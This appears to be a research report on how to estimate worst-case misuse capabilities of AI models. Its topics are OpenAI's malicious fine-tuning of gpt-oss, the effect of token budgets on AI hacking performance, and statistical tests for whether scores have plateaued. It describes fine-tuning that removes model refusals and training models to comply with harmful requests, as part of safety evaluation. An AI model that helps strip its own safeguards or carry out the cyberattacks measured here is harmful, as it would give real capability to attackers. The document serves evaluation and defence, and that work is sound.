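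The general failures are the more serious problem. Several of them, such as giving up too soon or leaving a slow command running, would count as spurious under METR's guidelines. Better software around the model might have fixed some of them. OpenAI's evidence shows that fine-tuning on hacking puzzles didn't fix them, but not that the model had reached its limit.

### Did performance saturate?

The researchers wanted to find the upper limit of gpt-oss's potential for misuse. Their evidence that performance levelled off comes almost entirely from test-time methods. The score on the tacit-knowledge test stayed flat as they added votes, and the hacking score rose only slightly as they let the model choose among more candidate actions.

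For the biology training run, by contrast, the researchers plot the free-response score against the number of training steps and report that it rose a great deal, but not that it had stopped rising when they ended the run. They also give no rule for when to end it. The final biology scores are therefore the best observed in one training run of unstated size. They may be close to the ceiling, but the study does not establish that.

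The hacking training at least had a stopping rule, called early stopping, in which trainers regularly test the model on tasks outside the training set and stop when it no longer improves on them. This is a modest form of testing until saturation, because it shows only when one particular dataset has stopped helping. With 264 training challenges, a model can start to memorise the training set long before it reaches the limit of what it can learn. The validation set was also small, and each challenge was worth about 2.5 points, so a real but slow improvement would have been hard to see.

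The final hacking score was also a pass@12 score, which can stay the same when training only makes a model more reliable on tasks it could already solve some of the time. The published comparison may therefore understate how much the training would help an adversary who gets only one attempt.

The researchers list three reasons why they may have fallen short of the maximum:

- **Data.** The training sets were small and patchy. They had many cryptography challenges, for example, but no real vulnerabilities that were unknown to the software's makers.
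- **Tools.** The model had only a basic browser and terminal. Other groups have improved results with scaffolds that keep track of progress and hand parts of a task to other agents. Specialised hacking software or a combination of several models might also have helped.
- **Knowledge.** Many harmful tasks depend more on knowing facts than on reasoning. Further pre-training, including on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, might add knowledge that RL does not.

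All of these are within reach of the adversary OpenAI describes. The model card acknowledges the problem for hacking, warning that those results are probably lower bounds, but it presents the biology results as a test of the model's upper-bound capabilities.

The shortfall matters less when the model is a long way from the danger level. On ProtocolQA, the whole training effort added 1.7 points, and an adversary would have needed another 26 to match the expert baseline. On the cyber ranges, the model made no progress. Results like these would have to be very wrong for the model to have High capability. But gpt-oss easily passed the expert baseline on the free-response test, so the case for a low biology risk depends heavily on the two protocol tests.

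### How OpenAI used the results

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in biology or cybersecurity even after the fine-tuning. OpenAI then considered marginal risk and decided that the release would not noticeably advance what open models could do in biology.

The second answer depended partly on timing. OpenAI at first compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, an open Chinese model, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally better. During testing, two other Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out and scored about as well as the fine-tuned gpt-oss on many of the biology tests. gpt-oss would have looked like more of an advance if OpenAI had decided a few weeks earlier.

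The comparison was also uneven because the researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals. This probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss is relative to them, which is an error on the side of caution. The test could still have underestimated how dangerous gpt-oss is in absolute terms.

### The outside review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers saw an early draft, details of the training data and results from a trial of the method on o4-mini. METR also read transcripts of the o4-mini tests. Its task was only to suggest better ways of bringing out dangerous capabilities, or additional tests, that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. It did not run the model or judge whether OpenAI should release it.

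METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. It considers that OpenAI carried out five of those and part of the sixth. Some of the recommendations changed the experiment. For instance, OpenAI added the protocols with deliberate errors to the training data after METR asked for material closer to ProtocolQA. METR thought ProtocolQA especially important because o3 had already beaten the experts on the other three biology tests OpenAI used at the time. A model's score on ProtocolQA could therefore decide whether OpenAI classed the model as High.

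Another urgent request from METR was for plots of how biology and hacking scores change with more test-time compute, which would help show whether performance had saturated. METR found such plots for only one evaluation, the tacit-knowledge test. OpenAI says it supplied them for both fields, and the published study does plot hacking scores against the number of samples. Neither METR nor OpenAI mentions a request for a plot of final scores at several fine-tuning budgets, which would have been the most useful plot for judging whether the training had reached its limit.

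OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from its reviewers. It turned down a proposal to let the model choose the best of several candidates in every evaluation. The company had tried this in part and expected little more from it. That expectation was reasonable given the flat results in hacking, but a test meant to find a maximum shouldn't rely on guesses about methods the evaluators could have tried.

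OpenAI only partly met METR's recommendation to set clear criteria for High, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised the point again, the company said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not disclose them or explain how it had set them. Outsiders know that gpt-oss scored 28% on ProtocolQA against an expert baseline of 54%, but not what score would have stopped the release. METR suggests that a developer could at least share its thresholds with outside reviewers before each test.

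METR also notes that OpenAI's threat model omits a route to misuse. A biology start-up with no malicious intent could pay to retrain gpt-oss heavily for its own purposes and publish the result, and a malicious user could then start from that version.

METR's review also had limits, because METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published study, though it says its conclusions did not change.

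### Later tests of open models

In July 2026, the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, an open-weight model about eight times the size of gpt-oss-120b. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes fine-tuning Inkling and a smaller version to bring out their worst-case capabilities, and credits OpenAI with the framework. The company trained both models to comply with harmful requests and found that they added no material risk in biology, chemistry or hacking beyond what existing open models posed.

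The "refusal-suppressed variants" in Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) correspond to the first of OpenAI's two stages. Thinking Machines Lab reports no training to make the models better at dangerous tasks, and it publishes no scores or curve from the study. OpenAI's results suggest that such a test can miss some gains, since removing refusals accounted for most of the free-response gain but none of the gain in tacit knowledge. It is unclear whether the same would hold for Inkling, particularly because a model with strong browsing skills at release would have less to gain from extra practice.

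Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its 2026 assessment because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It plans to include fine-tuning in future assessments. The assumption may be right about most malicious users, but they could still use fine-tuned versions that other people publish. Meta also says that a more comprehensive hacking evaluation would include fine-tuning, because some models described how to solve a challenge instead of solving it.

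These omissions matter more as open models improve. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) compares an open-weight Chinese model with a closed Anthropic model released in June. The two performed about equally well on three new cyber ranges, although neither completed the hardest. Sixteen months earlier, gpt-oss had scored zero on OpenAI's ranges. The scores are not directly comparable because the ranges differ, but a developer can no longer assume that an open model is so far from dangerous that underestimating its score by a few points would make no difference.

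## Raising the test-time compute budget

Letting a model work for longer is the simplest kind of adaptation, because it takes money but little skill and no training data. OpenAI gained almost nothing from doing this with gpt-oss in 2025. But on hacking tasks, many newer models keep improving well beyond the budgets that evaluators normally allow.

### One long attempt or many short ones

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) distinguishes two ways of using extra tokens. Serial compute extends a single attempt, so the model can explore and recover from mistakes. Parallel compute runs several separate attempts, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds.

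If attempts are independent and each has the same chance q of success, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)<sup>K</sup>. With q at 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance. The formula can underestimate the benefit of making one attempt longer, because it treats each extra block of tokens as a new attempt. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, points out that an unfinished attempt may already contain a workable strategy and only need more tokens to carry it out. Suppose a break-in takes 20 million tokens of connected work. Attempts of 5 million tokens will always fail, so the formula predicts that more compute will never help, but one attempt of 20 million tokens might succeed.

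Something like this happened with The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Serial compute better models an intruder inside a network, because each step depends on the last and starting again may mean losing access. Parallel compute fits a criminal group that attacks many companies or has only a week, since it can run attempts side by side.

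Parallel attempts are only useful to someone who can tell which of them worked. A pass@k score counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. This is appropriate for most hacking, where an attacker can tell, but pass@10 overstates the danger from someone who gets ten versions of a laboratory protocol and has no way to pick the right one. It is fairer then to score one answer, chosen by majority vote or by another model. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), whom METR quotes in a review of capability metrics, found that the share of problems solved at least once kept growing as the number of attempts increased by four orders of magnitude. Where no automatic check existed, the usual methods of choosing an answer stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

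### What 50 million tokens bought

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported experiments that AISI ran alongside Irregular, an AI security company. Each organization tested models on a selection of its own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, each consisting of one action and the response to it. Because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, AISI added a tool that compressed the history of long attempts.

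Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models levelled off sooner, while those released in November 2025 kept improving. AISI concludes that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical evaluations allow.

Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. On a logarithmic curve, that is 5.4 points per doubling, and another 25 points would take a total budget of 1.25 billion tokens.

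Such a curve is easy to mistake for a plateau. In this example, going from 40 million to 50 million tokens would add less than two points, and an evaluator who raised the budget in steps of 10 million might stop there. Yet the next doubling of the budget would still add 5.4 points. Evaluators should therefore judge whether performance has flattened by the gain from each doubling. The logarithmic pattern must end eventually, since no model can solve more than 100% of the tasks, but evaluators cannot tell from the pattern where the curve will bend.

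AISI cautions that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to measure success rates precisely, so the curves and plateaus could shift with more data. It also could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

At the 50-million-token limit, AISI spent about $10 on an average attempt and less than $60 on the most expensive. A novice with $1,000 could pay for about 100 average attempts, so even a threat model limited to such a novice has to include token budgets of this size.

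### The cheapest budget and the highest score

Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. When the limit is very low, almost every attempt stops too early and the cost per success is high. This cost falls as the limit rises, then climbs again once most of the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult tasks.

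These invented figures show how it arises:

| Spending limit per attempt | Attempts that succeed | Average spent per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 5% | $1.95 | $39 |
| $5 | 20% | $4.60 | $23 |
| $10 | 30% | $8.40 | $28 |
| $20 | 38% | $15.00 | $39 |

A $5 limit is the most economical, but the success rate is still rising at $20. A criminal who can choose among thousands of similar targets would set the limit near $5, while a state that needs to get into one particular network would spend more for a higher success rate.

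AISI suggests using the dip to get the most out of an evaluation without overspending. Stopping there makes sense for estimating what attacks will cost, but not for finding a model's maximum performance. The dip is an average over tasks, and the model solves some tasks only in longer attempts.

The dip also moves from one model to the next. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) compares that OpenAI model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Assuming the same price per token, GPT-6 Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

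### Seven benchmarks under similar rules

Hacking might be a special case, because success is so easy to check. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks from other fields:

- **TerminalBench** consists of tasks that the model carries out by typing commands.
- **SWE-Bench Pro** asks for changes to real software projects.
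- **FrontierMath** has very difficult mathematics problems.
- **Humanity's Last Exam** covers expert knowledge in many subjects.
- **HealthBench** grades medical advice against lists of criteria written by physicians. The researchers used its hard questions.

They also reused AISI's results on 71 short hacking tasks and on The Last Ones.

On the five new tests, each model had 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt and could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, while in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. An attempt ended if the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

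The researchers call a curve flat if it is rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points over the last doubling. By this standard, all ten models were still improving on the short hacking tasks at 50 million tokens, and all six on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within 16,000 tokens. Results were mixed on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. The two oldest models flattened first on FrontierMath, but that test had only 12 problems with five attempts at each, so one late success in 60 attempts is enough to make a flat curve count as rising.

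Three of the five models tested on The Last Ones were still improving at the limit. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, and Claude Mythos Preview near the top of the scale. AISI had found an earlier version of Mythos Preview still improving at 100 million tokens. The later version probably levelled off because it had little of the test left to complete, so this result doesn't show how it would do on a harder network.

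The next table compares three ways of using more compute. The first column of gains shows the improvement from the top of the usual published budget to the limit in this study. The second shows the improvement from the first submission to the best level reached with repeated submissions. The third compares one long attempt with ten shorter ones with the same total budget. Figures are percentage points averaged over models, except the first HealthBench figure, which is in points on that test's own scale.

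| Benchmark | Larger budget | Repeated submissions | Ten attempts instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 11.7 (1 million to 10 million tokens) | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.9 (64,000 to 5 million) | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench | 1.3 (7.3 million to 10 million) | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.3 (16 million to 30 million) | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench | 0.3 (16,000 to 10 million) | 14.2 | 28.3 |

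An evaluator who only extended single attempts on HealthBench would have reported a plateau and missed a gain of 28 points. Almost no attempts used the full 10 million tokens, because the models began repeating themselves and the rule against repetition ended the run. The flat curve shows that the models stopped producing new ideas within an attempt, not that millions of tokens of further work would be useless. More than 90% of the unsolved attempts on SWE-Bench Pro also ended in repetition.

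Telling the models whether their answers were right made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. The effect was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. McFadyen and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on the other three benchmarks.

Even without feedback, the scoring is generous because one correct answer among hundreds counts as a success. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most tests. HealthBench scores fell the most, because models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The lower scores are more realistic for an adversary who cannot judge the answers, although a small pilot suggested that another model could often pick the correct submission.

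Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A split that gave last year's models their highest scores may therefore understate what this year's models can do, so an evaluator has to try both short and long attempts for each new model.

### Long tasks run out of tokens first

AISI's July 2026 analysis measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with 80% reliability. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. For the best models on AISI's short hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

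The larger budget also made progress look faster. Among models released over the preceding year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, that shortens the doubling time by nearly 40%. A developer that uses low-budget scores to forecast when its models will become dangerous could therefore overestimate how much time it has.

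This seems to be because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI took 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR and found the fewest tokens any model had used to solve each one. This minimum grew as a power of the time a human needs for the task, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1. An hour-long task would then need roughly 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. AISI's own illustration rises faster, from thousands of tokens for a minute's work to millions for an hour's, so the relationship is only a rough guide. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these often matter most for risk.

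Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, argues that people conflate two reasons for rising token use. A model may be doing larger tasks at the same fraction of what a person would charge, or it may be spending more relative to a person on tasks of the same size. Only the second brings the cost of AI closer to that of human labour. For a misuse estimate, the distinction helps predict where performance will level off as the budget grows. If performance rises because larger budgets let the model finish longer tasks, it will keep rising until the budget covers the longest task the model can manage, or the longest one in the test.

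He also objects to calculating small-budget scores from large-budget runs, as Kassianik and colleagues did with their dollar limits and AISI did with its 2.5-million-token horizons. A model told that its budget is small might explore less and finish sooner, so the calculated small-budget scores are probably too low. The climb from 2 hours to 14 may therefore be somewhat exaggerated, though the 14-hour figure itself is unaffected. The method also can't calculate large-budget scores from small-budget runs. Kassianik and colleagues found almost no difference between budgets for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and explain that they had stopped its runs at a low limit, which left little high-budget work to compare.

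AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach has stopped growing. Reach is the set of tasks a model can solve at all, and McFadyen and colleagues count a task only if at least two separate attempts solved it. Suppose a model solves 40 tasks with 10 million tokens, 46 with 20 million, and the same 46 with 40 million. The minimum informative budget would be about 20 million tokens. The model's average score might still rise with a larger budget, because it could solve the same 46 tasks more reliably.

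This is a sensible stopping rule, but it has two weaknesses for a worst-case test. A task that one attempt in fifty solves would usually not count towards reach, even though an adversary who can retry hundreds of times needs only one success. Reach also stops growing when a test has no harder tasks left. Separately, newer models usually make better use of large budgets, so a budget established for one model is likely to be too low for its successor.

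### Evidence that the curves do flatten

The clearest counter-evidence comes from METR (2026), which measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 on software tasks using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming scaffold. METR first allowed 8 million tokens, saw that the curve had not clearly levelled off, and repeated the test with 32 million, but the preliminary result barely changed.

This agrees with the tiny gain on SWE-Bench Pro above 16 million tokens. It is also compatible with AISI's report that software scores rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, since that rise comes before scores flatten. But software has no fixed limit of this kind. AISI notes that a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not on MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. That work would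 have taken a human engineer weeks. METR's result may therefore reflect the length of its tasks, or Opus 4.5 itself, more than programming in general.

Cunningham (2026), of METR, argues more broadly in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all. If so, spending on agents solves many problems at low cost but soon reaches a limit beyond which spending more doesn't help. AISI's results are more consistent with this than they first appear. A run that costs under $60 is cheap next to several hours of an expert's time, so going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens may still be below the limit. It matters a great deal to a threat model whether the limit for hacking is $100 or $10,000, and AISI did not spend enough in these experiments to find out.

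Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked for plateaus in performance across many models. He was a fellow with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), though the conclusions are his own. For each half-year of releases, he plotted the average score of the ten best models at each level of token use. The curves flattened in every period, but scores generally peaked at higher token counts in later periods.

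His data compare different models, which weakens the inference. A model that uses many tokens may be inefficient, so a low score at high token counts does not show that any single model had stopped benefiting from more compute. When he compares three reasoning settings within each of the two versions of gpt-oss, scores usually rise with the number of tokens. Still, the pattern across models is a good reason to doubt that extra tokens alone can raise a model's score without limit.

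### Predicting expensive results from cheap runs

High-budget tests can cost far more than AISI's $10 average. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), citing AISI, puts the cost of one attempt on a cyber range at roughly $3,000 to $5,000, so five attempts by one model would cost $15,000 to $25,000. In July, AISI said it was developing ways to forecast such results from cheaper runs. Researchers have since made some progress on related problems, but none of the work described here reliably predicts a model's high-budget hacking score.

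Some methods reduce the total compute needed to test a model at a fixed test-time budget. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (August 2026) introduces a program that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. It saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs on public tests, including mathematics and science questions. The program requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because one rare success may be what the evaluator is looking for. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a system that predicts during a run whether the agent will succeed and ends the run early. An evaluator estimating maximum performance would have to check that the system doesn't cut off slow successes, which are the reason for having a large budget.

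A lack of recent progress is a poor reason to stop a run. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) examines agents that work for hours and receive a score after each attempt. Restarting them after a stretch without improvement did no better than well-tuned alternatives that used the same amount of time. Moving time from a working run to a fresh one lowered the score by 5.8 points in one comparison and 5.1 in another. The size of later gains depended on headroom, the gap between the current score and what other models had achieved on the task. For a model that is already the best, what other models have achieved may be too low a reference point.

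Evaluators can also avoid counting an unfinished run as proof of failure. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) uses methods from survival analysis, the statistics of how long events take to happen. It treats a run that used up its budget as censored, meaning the agent might have succeeded later, and calculates an upper bound on the number of steps an agent will need.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the forecast AISI wants. In this study, language models predicted the later progress of research agents from the early part of their runs. For a single run, the forecasts were no better than assuming the score would not change. When the forecasters saw several runs of each task together, they ranked the tasks fairly well by how much improvement was still to come, with a rank correlation of 0.72. If this carries over to hacking, evaluators could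 run every task with a small compute budget and save the largest budgets for the tasks with the most room to improve, but they would still have to do the long runs to learn the scores.

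## Deciding whether a curve has flattened and estimating its ceiling

Once evaluators have scores at several budgets, they need a rule for deciding whether the curve has flattened. Researchers who attack image classifiers already use one. Their attacks change a picture slightly, over many rounds, until the classifier mislabels it. Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise anyone testing a defence to plot the attack's success rate against the number of rounds, then check that doubling the rounds does not raise the success rate. If it does, the tester stopped too early and overestimated the defence.

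Running a fixed number of rounds would not work as well as checking for a plateau. Attackers who can use the classifier's internal workings usually reach a plateau within 1,000 rounds, but those who see only its outputs may need more than 100,000 queries, and some attacks have taken a million rounds. Carlini and colleagues add that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 rounds but not 1,000, so testers should err towards more rounds. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) apply the same check to harmful fine-tuning by measuring models at 21 points during training.

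Dangerous-capability tests are a harder case because doubling a large fine-tuning run is expensive and scores based on a limited number of tasks vary by chance, even when the model has not changed. Even if a curve passes the doubling test, we still would not know how much a third or fourth doubling would add.

### Plotting the budget on a logarithmic axis

As with AISI's token curves, a score that rises by the same amount with every doubling of the budget can seem to level off if the budget increases in equal steps. It also seems to level off on a plot with a linear budget axis, because the last doubling takes up half the axis. On a logarithmic axis, every doubling takes up the same width, so the score forms a straight, rising line.

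The budgets should therefore also be evenly spaced in doublings. With ten checkpoints at equal intervals along a training run, five fall in the last doubling and the early part of the curve is almost empty.

### How noise imitates a plateau

The standard error of a score is the typical size of its chance error. With 100 tasks and a true success rate of 40%, it is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 5 points. A gain is the difference between two scores, so it includes the chance errors of both. If the evaluators use different tasks each time, the standard error of the gain is about 7 points.

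Suppose the last doubling really added 5 points. With 100 tasks, the later checkpoint would still score no higher than the earlier one about a quarter of the time. A conventional significance test, which raises a false alarm 5% of the time, would detect the gain only 11% of the time. This chance of detecting a real effect is the test's statistical power. To raise it to the usual 80%, the evaluators would need

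n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.24 / 0.05² ≈ 1,500 tasks per checkpoint.

Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, 0.24 is 0.4 × 0.6, and 0.05 is the gain. Few dangerous-capability tests are close to this size. Cybench has about 40 challenges, and OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA has 108 questions.

Evaluators can get the same precision from fewer tasks by averaging over repeated attempts at each one. Some of the noise in a score comes from the choice of tasks, and some from the model, which may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that the noise from the model is usually larger. Averaging reduces this noise, and in controlled experiments it can reveal differences several times smaller than would otherwise be detectable.

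The first kind mostly cancels out if evaluators test both checkpoints on the same tasks and compare the results task by task. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends such paired comparisons over comparing two averages. The next table shows why evaluators should do both. It assumes that the model's randomness accounts for 0.14 of the 0.24 variance and that the gain differs between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points.

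| Tasks | Attempts per task | Same tasks both times? | Standard error of the gain | Chance of detecting a 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | No | 6.9 points | 11% |
| 100 | 1 | Yes | 5.4 points | 15% |
| 100 | 13 | No | 4.7 points | 19% |
| 100 | 13 | Yes | 1.8 points | 80% |
| 1,500 | 1 | No | 1.8 points | 80% |

Pairing and repetition work best together, because pairing barely helps when the model's randomness is large and repetition barely helps when the tasks differ. Using both is as effective as adding 1,400 tasks, although the evaluators still have to run about 1,300 attempts per checkpoint.

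Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so thirteen attempts at each of 100 tasks provide less information than one attempt at each of 1,300 tasks. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for calculating standard errors, reports that correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as those that ignore this correlation. The mistake is common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. In a saturation test, this error makes evaluators too confident that a small measured gain rules out a large real one.

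OpenAI's intervals for the hacking scores in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* have a related weakness. OpenAI calculated them by resampling the attempts at each challenge, so they don't account for chance in which challenges were on the test. This matters less for comparing two versions of gpt-oss on the same challenges than for judging how well either would do on new ones. The intervals also run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so they cover 90% of the resampled scores, not the stated 95%.

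Repeated attempts with one trained model also cannot show how much training results vary. Two fine-tuning runs with the same recipe can end at different scores because they use different random seeds, which affect things like the order of the examples. Evaluators need to repeat at least the most important runs from the start. An adversary can also repeat the training and keep the best result.

#### The bias from picking the best checkpoint

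Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 40%, and each score has an independent standard error of 5 points. The highest score will average about 47.5%. With twenty checkpoints, it will average about 49%. A plot of the best score so far therefore keeps rising slowly even when the model has stopped improving.

The same bias can hide real progress. If an early checkpoint scores 48% by luck, a later one with a true rate of 45% usually won't beat it, and the best-so-far curve will look flat. The bias is smaller when all the checkpoints face the same tasks, because they share part of the error. Choosing checkpoints on the development set and scoring them on the held-out set removes the bias. Fitting one curve through all the scores also avoids relying on the luckiest one.

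### When the test has no room left

A score can also stop rising because the test has no tasks left that could show further improvement. This is called benchmark saturation. It differs from a plateau as used here, which is a property of the model and the adaptation method rather than of the test. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Akhtar and colleagues found signs of benchmark saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

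The highest possible score on a test may be well below 100%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, contain errors, so a model can hardly score much above 93% without cheating. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. An evaluator who did not know about the errors might mistake a score of 92% for the limit of the model's ability.

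Estimates also become much less precise near the top of a test. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR described even its expanded set of software tasks as nearly saturated. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks about 12 hours long half the time, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

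The bottom of the scale causes the same problem. Without hints, every model scored 0% on OpenAI's cyber ranges. A model could have improved a great deal without completing a whole attack, so the flat scores were poor evidence that adaptation had stopped working.

Evaluators can find out which kind of plateau they have by asking experts to solve the tasks that the model still fails. If the experts succeed, the test can still measure improvement. If the tasks are broken, the evaluators should repair or remove them. If the model solves nearly every solvable task, only harder tasks can show the limit of its ability.

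When harder tasks are not available, transcripts of the solved ones may help. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* took tasks that the three best earlier models had all solved and had a language-model judge compare pairs of successful transcripts. It used these comparisons to predict how well newer models would do on harder tasks. The squared error was 5.3 times smaller than when assuming that every new model was as capable as the average earlier one. Hiding the models' reasoning or their use of tools made the predictions for cybersecurity much worse.

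An evaluator could compare transcripts from two stages of adaptation in this way to see whether the model was still getting better at tasks it already solved. But the study compared different models rather than successive versions of one. The method also underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025, because the judge had no similar models to compare them with. It might also underestimate a model that gains a new way of working through adaptation.

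### Fitting a curve with a ceiling

To estimate a level that they have not reached, evaluators can fit a mathematical curve to the scores they have. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

R = R<sub>0</sub> + (A − R<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub>/C)<sup>B</sup>)

- **C** is the compute spent on RL, and **R** is the score it produces, on a scale from 0 to 1.
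- **R<sub>0</sub>** is the score before this training.
- **A** is the ceiling, the score that R approaches as C grows.
- **C<sub>mid</sub>** is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- **B** sets the steepness. A high B packs most of the gain into a few doublings, while a low B spreads it over many.

With R<sub>0</sub> = 0.2, A = 0.6, B = 1 and C<sub>mid</sub> = 1,000, the curve gives these scores:

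| Compute | Score | Gain from the last doubling | Gain still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 6.7 points | 20.0 points |
| 2,000 | 0.47 | 6.7 points | 13.3 points |
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 5.3 points | 8.0 points |
| 8,000 | 0.56 | 3.6 points | 4.4 points |
| 16,000 | 0.58 | 2.1 points | 2.4 points |
| 32,000 | 0.59 | 1.1 points | 1.2 points |

Towards the bottom of the table, the gain still to come is close to the gain from the last doubling. Far along the curve, the remaining gain r is roughly proportional to 1/C<sup>B</sup>. One doubling earlier, it was therefore 2<sup>B</sup> times as large. The last doubling added the difference, r × (2<sup>B</sup> − 1), so

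gain still to come ≈ gain from the last doubling / (2<sup>B</sup> − 1).

If the last doubling added 1 point, the remaining gain is a third of a point when B is 2, 1 point when B is 1, 2.4 points when B is 0.5, and 5.3 points when B is 0.25. The same small gain can therefore mean that performance is near its ceiling or that it still has several times that gain left to rise. Until the curve is far along, the formula underestimates the remaining gain, as it does at 8,000 units in the table.

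A flat stretch is better evidence of a ceiling if it follows a steep one, because an S-shaped curve is also flat at the beginning. If B is 2 and C<sub>mid</sub> is 10,000, with the same R<sub>0</sub> and A, going from 500 to 1,000 units adds only 0.3 points. An evaluator who stopped there would conclude from the doubling test that the curve had flattened, even though the score could still rise by nearly 40 points.

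Evaluators can estimate B from how quickly the gains shrink, since far along the curve each gain is 2<sup>B</sup> times smaller than the one before. In the invented example where evaluators spent up to $256,000, the last three gains were 6, 3 and 1 points. The ratios between them are 2 and 3, so B is between 1 and 1.6 and the remaining gain is between half a point and one point, which is consistent with a ceiling of about 65%. In a real test with a standard error of 2 points on every gain, these ratios would be almost meaningless, so fitting the whole curve is better.

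#### How well the fits predicted longer runs

Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, they gave it 16 attempts at each of 1,000 held-out problems. They fitted the curve to scores from the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 100,000. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 0.645, and the later scores followed it closely. For a larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the scores up to 45,000.

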